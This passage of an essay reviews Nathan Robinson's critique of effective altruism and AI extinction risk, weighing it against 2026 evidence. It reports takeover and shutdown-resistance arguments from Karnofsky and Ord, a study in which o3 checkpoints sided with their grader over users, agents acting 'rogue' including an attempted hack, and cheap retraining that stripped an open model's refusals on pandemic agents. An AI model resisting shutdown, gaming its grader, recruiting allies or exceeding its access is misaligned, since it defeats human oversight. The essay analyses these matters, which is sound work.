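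Other philosophers have tried to explain why extinction would be bad without adding up happy lives. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that billions of people will die anyway, many of them horribly, but that in an extinction nobody survives them. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* discusses Samuel Scheffler's answer that humanity's survival matters to us more than we usually notice, and our own survival less. Someone looking for a cancer cure might well lose heart on learning that the world would end soon after her own peaceful death. But Robinson also has some support. The philosopher Toby Handfield thinks our descendants will probably face a conflict between loyalty to their own kind and an impartial duty to end the species.

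Much of this doesn't affect what anyone should do this century. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save 8 million of the 8 billion people now alive, in expectation. Saving that many people through GiveWell's charities, at $5,000 each, would cost $40 billion, if the charities could find that many people to help at that price. A programme that actually achieved the reduction for less would therefore save more lives per dollar than those charities, even counting only people alive today. Nonzero's *The Case for Shorttermism* raises the general question of whether saving the world requires concern for the unborn.

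Longtermism does make a difference to the calculation when the reduction in risk is small. If the $40 billion reduced the risk by only 0.001 percentage points, it would save 80,000 living people at $500,000 each, and bed nets would be far better unless future generations counted. Robinson's indifference to the very long run is no reason to ignore a large risk in his readers' lifetimes. He needs to show that the risk is tiny, as he tries to do for AI.

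### The 80,000 Hours list

In 2022 the top four problems on 80,000 Hours' list were artificial intelligence, research into global priorities, building effective altruism, and pandemics. Nuclear security, better decision-making in institutions, and extreme risks from climate change came next. Great power conflict was in a separate group of issues that the organisation hadn't studied as much but thought could be as pressing. Robinson finds most of this absurd. Researching priorities seems unnecessary to him because he already knows what they are: stopping war, fascism and environmental disaster, and giving everyone decent housing, food, health care and education. Kaufman's question to socialists about how to choose among such causes applies here too.

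Robinson calls the third priority a "moral pyramid scheme", in which people do good by recruiting others, who in turn do good by recruiting others. The joke describes a real danger. A recruiter who brings in two people doubles her impact if each does as much good as she would have done, but if they only recruit more recruiters, nobody receives direct help such as a bed net. Every political movement runs the same risk, including Robinson's, since his last appeal to his readers is to join "the hard but rewarding work of growing the global Left".

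Robinson thinks pandemics are the one priority that makes sense, and he gives 80,000 Hours great credit for its warnings before Covid-19. But he objects to its caring about them because an engineered pandemic might kill everyone. He admits that better tests, vaccines and limits on dangerous research would help in ordinary outbreaks too. Still, he is right that someone worried mainly about extinction has less reason to ask whether poor patients get the same treatment as rich ones.

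Climate change ranks lower partly because it is less neglected, meaning that it already receives more money and work. Effective altruists treat neglectedness as a reason to work on a problem, because the first people to arrive can take the best opportunities. In a common simple model, each doubling of spending produces the same amount of progress, so the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to current spending. 80,000 Hours put climate spending at over $640 billion a year. Compared with a hypothetical problem that receives $100 million a year, climate change would have to be 6,400 times as important, or 6,400 times as easy to make progress on, for an extra dollar to do as much good.

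Robinson replies, "Yeah, other people clearly have the climate problem under control." 80,000 Hours had said it would love to see more people working on climate change, and would be even more excited to see them work on its top problems. It hadn't said that others had the climate problem under control. A better objection is that $640 billion is the wrong number. Much of it pays for things like solar farms, so a prospective campaigner can't use it to judge whether the climate movement needs her. The logarithmic model also assumes diminishing returns, and critics such as Broi think that assumption fails for mass movements.

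Robinson adds that the neglectedness criterion steers people away from popular causes and devalues teachers, nurses and social workers. It would do so if it were used to rank people, but as advice to someone deciding what to do next it is self-correcting, because a problem that attracts many people is no longer neglected.

The ranking also depends on severity. 80,000 Hours thought it unlikely that even 13 degrees of warming would "directly cause" human extinction. Robinson says its claims about climate science are wrong but doesn't say which ones. He should have paid more attention to the word "directly", because extreme heat could also contribute to famine or to war between nuclear powers. He also quotes Bostrom's argument that economic growth will far exceed the economic damage from warming, since world GDP per head rose by some 860 per cent in the twentieth century. Bostrom does call the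 damage "a huge harm", but GDP per head is an average, so it doesn't show how the growth and the flooding are distributed.

The forum poster who thought the climate ranking looked bad also called it "understandable" and accepted that it might be fully justified in theory. The worry about recruitment was practical, since building the movement is third on the list. 80,000 Hours has since moved further from Robinson's position, announcing in 2025 that it would concentrate on helping the arrival of human-level AI go well.

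### Who sets the priorities

Finally, Robinson criticizes the people who write the list. He thinks effective altruists have little interest in what anyone except Oxford philosophy professors considers a global priority, and he sees a racist side to much of their thinking. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru told him that the movement flatters the rich by telling them that they, rather than people who have fought oppression for centuries, will save humanity.

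Robinson's most damaging evidence is an interview in which someone pointed out to Peter Singer that the thinkers he seemed to respect were all white men. Singer said he wanted to work with people "at a level of discussion that I'm interested in", and that he didn't know the work of many Africans who were "participating in the same discussion" as the people the interviewer had named. On a generous reading, he was admitting that he hadn't read much African philosophy, but that is still embarrassing for someone who has spent fifty years telling people how to help the global poor.

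Robinson reports, through Torres, that a prominent effective altruist thinks saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. The quotation comes from the philosopher Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis. Beckstead argued that saving lives in rich countries may have larger knock-on effects on future generations, because rich countries produce more innovation. He wasn't saying that rich people's lives are worth more in themselves. Other things are also far from equal, since saving a life costs so much less in a poor country. This context removes the suggestion of contempt, but Beckstead's argument still makes existing inequality a reason to favour the people who benefit from it.

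Bostrom warned against "frittering" altruism away on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Robinson's wording suggests that Bostrom gave helping the global poor as an example, but he didn't. Robinson is fairer when he quotes Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be priorities one to four, because he keeps the condition that this holds for utilitarians.

The figures on who effective altruists are mostly support Robinson. In the movement's 2020 survey, roughly seven in ten respondents were men and three in four were white. The forum poster who asked for such statistics gave a smaller sample from an introductory course on AI safety, where half of the poster's technical group and a fifth of the governance group were not white. The poster expected the movement's image to improve with time and more outreach to schools.

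A group like that could still be right about pandemics, but it could also miss something that other people would notice, and the remedy is to ask them. Effective altruists have sometimes done this. With GiveWell's support, the research organisation IDinsight asked poor households in Ghana and Kenya how they weighed saving lives against raising incomes. GiveWell gave more weight to saving lives as a result. This is a direct counterexample to Robinson's claim of indifference, although IDinsight did not ask the households to rank AI against climate change.

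Whose priorities count also depends on money, and effective altruism may soon have much more of it. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, called the AI company Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and warned in September that its stock market flotation would bring the movement billions of dollars. In late November MacAskill told the Sunday Times about "a huge unlock of charitable money" over the coming year. The blogger nescio13 (2026), in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future*, who criticises longtermism but not effective altruism, is happy for his effective altruist friends but wonders whether the money is a bit like winning a hand of whist on the Titanic.

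## The dismissal of AI risk and how it has fared

Artificial intelligence was at the top of the 80,000 Hours list, but Robinson leaves it until late in his essay. He says he finds it hard to fairly present the case for worrying because he thinks it is "so unpersuasive and stupid". In his summary, computers become as intelligent as humans, make themselves even more intelligent, and then outwit anyone who tries to stop them. If we have programmed them badly, they may decide to take over the world.

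Robinson quotes two effective altruists at length to show how arguments about AI risk sound. Holden Karnofsky imagines AIs recruiting human allies with blackmail, tips on making money, or promises of better treatment once the machines are in charge. The allies would rent servers and buy property for an "AI headquarters", which the authorities would struggle to deal with because it would officially belong to people. Toby Ord argues that a sufficiently intelligent system trying to maximise its reward would resist being switched off, because that would reduce its reward. For the same reason, it would resist changes to its goals and try to acquire more resources.

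Robinson thinks all this reads like "(very creative!) dystopian fiction". That is a fair description of Karnofsky's passage, which is a story about how a takeover might go. Ord's passage is an argument, with a premise about the system's goals and a conclusion about what it will do. Some researchers have now tested parts of that argument.

### The missing blueprint

People who worry about AI often compare it to the atomic bomb, which we would have wanted to control before anyone built it. Robinson thinks the comparison weakens their case. Early physicists disagreed about whether a bomb was feasible, but those who thought it was could explain how to make one. He says nobody has explained how to make a superintelligence. In a footnote he cites the computer scientist Erik J. Larson, who says that theories about minds emerging from technology, unlike theories about nuclear chain reactions, can't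 be tested.

80,000 Hours had suggested that a powerful enough computer should be able to simulate a human brain. Robinson answers that we would first need to understand the brain far better. Karnofsky had offered a thought experiment in which digital neurons replace all of a person's real ones and nothing changes. Robinson objects that this assumes its conclusion, that digital parts can do everything neurons do. He is right, but an AI could be dangerous without copying a brain.

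The computer scientist Cal Newport still makes a version of the blueprint argument. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* he imagines a scientist who is sure we will soon bring back the dinosaurs. Her colleagues would demand a specific reason, and would laugh at her if she had only wild extrapolations and a sense that genetics was moving fast. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026), Newport wrote that "we have no idea how to create such machines" and that bigger language models won't be nearly enough. AI companies hope their models will find the missing steps by programming better versions of themselves. Newport calls this idea a rhetorical crutch that futurists have used since the 1960s.

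Having a blueprint for the atomic bomb didn't convince everyone that it would work. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, recalls what Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at Annapolis, told President Truman: "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." AI developers also rely on theory much less than the bomb's designers did. They train larger systems for longer and then measure what the systems can do, so they can build something that works before they can explain why.

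Robinson laughed at 80,000 Hours for illustrating AI progress with computer-generated pictures of cats in hoodies. There is better evidence now. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026), reports time horizons, where a model's horizon is how long a task would take a skilled human if the model completes such tasks half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace held for another year, 27 hours would become roughly 270, or nearly seven working weeks.

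That last step is the kind of extrapolation Robinson dislikes, and he would have a point, because trends stop, METR's tasks are largely about software, and the model fails half the time. But his remark that "a core property of AI is that it's unintelligent" is out of date. It is hard to call a system unintelligent when it can do three days of a skilled programmer's work, even unreliably. Whether anyone can build a superintelligence is still an open question. Newport can fairly say that nobody has shown how, but he goes too far when he says that OpenAI and Anthropic are unable to do it, because the lack of a known method doesn't prove that they won't find one.

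### The portrait and the frame

Robinson uses his best imagery to argue that becoming more capable doesn't give a machine motives of its own. He says pocket calculators beat us at arithmetic, but getting even better at it won't make them turn on us. Similarly, a portrait doesn't "develop a mind of its own, and hop out of the frame", however realistic it is.

Robinson is right that skill alone doesn't create a will. But unlike a portrait, an AI agent is trained to get things done. Developers reward these systems, which carry out long tasks by themselves, for results. Ord's argument starts from this training, and in the passage Robinson quotes, Ord even says that resistance to being shut down would not come from fear, resentment or an urge to survive.

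Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested something close to Ord's premise. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided with the grader more. This sort of training can therefore push a model towards pleasing whoever scores it, which is a problem for anyone relying on the portrait. But Ord assumes a "single-minded" pursuit of reward, which is much stronger than a growing tendency, and siding with a grader is different from refusing to be switched off.

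Agents have also misbehaved outside such experiments. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases involving its own agents by mid-October 2026. People disagree about what to call such behaviour. After an OpenAI model tried to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, AIhub (2026) asked several researchers whether "rogue" was a fair word. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University said it was, "in some sense", and compared the case to an ordinary program that damages your files before you can stop it. Such a program does this damage without having a will.

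Newport blames OpenAI, which he says took a common technology, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released the agents into a poorly secured environment, all to do well on a hacking test. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation challenge. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" from such companies. So far the record fits that description better than it fits Karnofsky's AI headquarters. But the same companies will be training more capable agents, so their carelessness is hardly a reason to relax about those agents.

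### Science fiction and invented odds

In *Nathan Robinson’s Primary Argument Against AI Risk*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog replied to a tweet by Robinson rather than to "Defective Altruism". The journalist Garrison Lovely had written an article for the socialist magazine Jacobin that defended longtermism and mentioned AI risk. Lovely shared the article, and according to the post, Robinson dismissed it because it sounded like science fiction.

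Bentham's Bulldog points out that nuclear war and warming of more than five degrees also sound like science fiction. Most accurate predictions about technology would have sounded that way a generation earlier. If most astronomers expected aliens with unpredictable goals to arrive in 50 years, it would be foolish to ignore the prediction because it sounded like science fiction. This is a good answer to the tweet, but it is less fair to Robinson's overall view. The post says he offers no other argument for that view, though his essay also includes the arguments about the bomb and the portrait.

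Only part of the post's own argument has held up. The post warns that an AI told to cure cancer might destroy the world, because that would end cancer, and that we can't program a machine to do what we want instead of what we say. This seems odd today, since chatbots usually understand what people mean. The remaining worry is that a system that understands what we want might not do it if its training rewarded something else.

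The post also cites surveys rather carelessly. It quotes one in which AI researchers gave a 10 per cent chance of a bad outcome and a 5 per cent chance of an "Extremely Bad" one, such as human extinction. Later it says that "the mean expert prediction is a 10% risk of AI wiping us out". The quotation comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Katja Grace and colleagues, which reports medians, including the 5 per cent for outcomes such as extinction. A mean can be higher than a median if some respondents are very worried, but the post gives no source for its mean. A stronger figure was available from a 2022 survey, which Lovely later cited. Nearly half of its machine learning researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe.

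Robinson would be unmoved by any of these numbers. He complains of "made-up meaningless probabilities" that dress up hunches as science, and averaging a few hundred hunches doesn't turn them into a measurement. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, shows where the trouble lies. He treats risk as a product:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

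The hazard is the probability that the dangerous thing happens, the exposure is the value of what it threatens, and the vulnerability is how badly the threatened thing would be damaged. For extinction, the exposure is enormous. But Benthall objects that people just call the hazard "AI", which he considers far too vague, and he thinks mundane harms are much more likely.

We can't learn from any survey whether the risk is nearer 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. But everyone alive is exposed to it, so even the lower figure would justify a lot of work if that work had a decent chance of helping. Robinson's dismissal therefore also rests on a guess about the odds, and he was willing to make such a guess about Singer's plan to end poverty.

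### Gebru and the harms at hand

Robinson expects his critics to say that he doesn't know the field, so he consulted Timnit Gebru, who does. She co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company forced her out, after she produced a paper on how its AI projects could reinforce social injustice. When he told her that he doubted the "hypothetical superintelligent computer monster", she replied that he was correct and that "what they're selling is bullshit". The dangers she named were AI that makes oil and gas companies more efficient, AI that helps the police criminalise people, and AI that kills remotely and makes wars easier to enter.

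Gebru knows a lot about AI, but so do many people who disagree with her. Brookings notes that in May 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the AI industry. A company might like people to think its product is that powerful, but Nielsen finds explanations based on self-interest too glib, because many of the people who worry have given up fortunes they could have made by building AI. He thinks the two camps sincerely hold different assumptions.

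Robinson's own list of real problems, which included convincing fakes, lost jobs and autonomous weapons, has held up well. Nieman Lab (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* that spending on such ads in the American midterm elections was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Some of the ads only used AI in place of stock footage, but others were deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. By October 11 the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70 per cent of them didn't disclose it, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

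The evidence on jobs is weaker. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described in Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), found that America has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The gap comes from people employers never hired, and the report names AI only as a possible cause.

Robinson had feared swarms of military drones that choose their own targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes a less exotic use of AI, in which Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to press reports citing American officials, the causes were old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

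These harms are real, but Robinson also claims that fear of extinction distracts people from them. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) suggests more specifically that exaggerating what AI can do encourages armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready. That is plausible, but salesmen seem more likely to cause this than people who warn that AI may escape our control. Politicians also don't have to choose between addressing present harms and extinction risk. Vanden Heuvel (2026) quotes Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez calling for a halt to the expansion of data centres until there is a framework for dealing with the "existential harm AI poses to our society". The senator who joins her in calling for a moratorium mentions the economy, democracy and the future of humanity in one sentence.

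Robinson's list also includes the claim that computing will make it easier for ordinary people to produce dangerous weapons, which is one way the AI danger he mocks could arise. Nielsen builds his whole case on this, asking what a doomsday cult could do with an extremely capable scientific adviser. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the sarin attacks of the 1990s, had more than 10,000 recruits and, according to one historian, enough sarin to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed only dozens because its members were not very good at carrying them out.

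Companies can train their models to refuse such requests, but the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that retraining an open model to give far more help with pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars. Nielsen thinks the best reply is that governments will control laboratory equipment and screen orders for genetic material, much as they have coped with earlier technologies. But he fears that AI may speed up discovery too much for them to keep up. This argument doesn't depend on a machine that wants to take over, so Robinson can't answer it by rejecting stories about such machines.

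### Robinson and the left since 2022

Lovely has tried hardest to persuade socialists that they should care about extinction. The Jacobin article of his that Robinson dismissed argued that socialism would be good for the long-term future, so the left should be interested in longtermism. Lovely's cover story for the magazine's winter 2024 issue relies more on suspicion of the rich. It opens with powerful men who seem relaxed about machines replacing humans, including Google's co-founder Larry Page, who has reportedly called attempts to prevent this "speciesist".

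Lovely also responds to the common suggestion that we could just unplug a dangerous AI. He says a model powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and that it might be easier to unplug the New York Stock Exchange. Friends on the left tell him that capitalism is the real superintelligence with the wrong goals, which doesn't reassure him. His argument ought to appeal to Robinson, since it requires neither utilitarianism nor any wish to fill the universe with people. It is weaker as a case for ending capitalism, because the Soviet Union had no capitalists and still built nuclear and biological weapons and had the accident at Chernobyl. Lovely reports that the philosopher David Chalmers told him socialist societies would also face strong pressure to build advanced AI.

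Much of the left has gone the other way. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes left-wing magazines that describe chatbots as next-word predictors, and traces the idea to a 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots" that Gebru co-wrote. The article compares this to saying that carbon dioxide can't matter because it makes up only 0.04 per cent of the atmosphere. Both descriptions are roughly accurate, though it is debatable whether the one about chatbots still covers everything they do, and neither indicates how large the effects will be.

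Robinson has also been curious about AI. In 2022 he was delighted with an image generator that designed cars in the style of the architect Gaudí. That December, in *Let ChatGPT Convert You To Socialism* (Robinson 2022), he got the chatbot to write a poem about Toussaint, the Haitian revolutionary, going to the dentist, then told it that the third stanza was terrible and to make it better. In *The Problem With AI Is the Problem With Capitalism*, published in Jacobin in March 2023, he wrote that image generators "appear to be genuinely creative" and can produce surprising and even beautiful work, though six months earlier he had called AI unintelligent by nature. He blames the threat to artists on an economy in which people must sell their skills to survive, and thinks that without capitalism the same machines could free us from drudgery.

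By October 2026 Robinson was keeping AI-generated writing and illustrations out of his own magazine, Current Affairs. In *Why We're Banning AI*, he objects to giving readers things that look like someone's thoughts but are "the product of disembodied mathematical formulas". The ban is narrower than that title suggests, because the union contract lets journalists use AI in the course of their work but not to write or illustrate their pieces (Werdmuller 2026, *Current Affairs says it's banning AI*). Robinson's main concern is still that technology should help workers rather than replace them.

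None of these articles takes back what he wrote about extinction, but his magazine, Current Affairs, has changed its tone. By late September 2026 it had published *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, which says that AI clearly risks many kinds of catastrophe "whether or not it will bring about our extinction". In 2022 Robinson told his readers to ask for proof before panicking about monsters under the bed. The newer article's title implies that a company should stop building a product it believes could wipe out humanity, whether or not anyone has proof.
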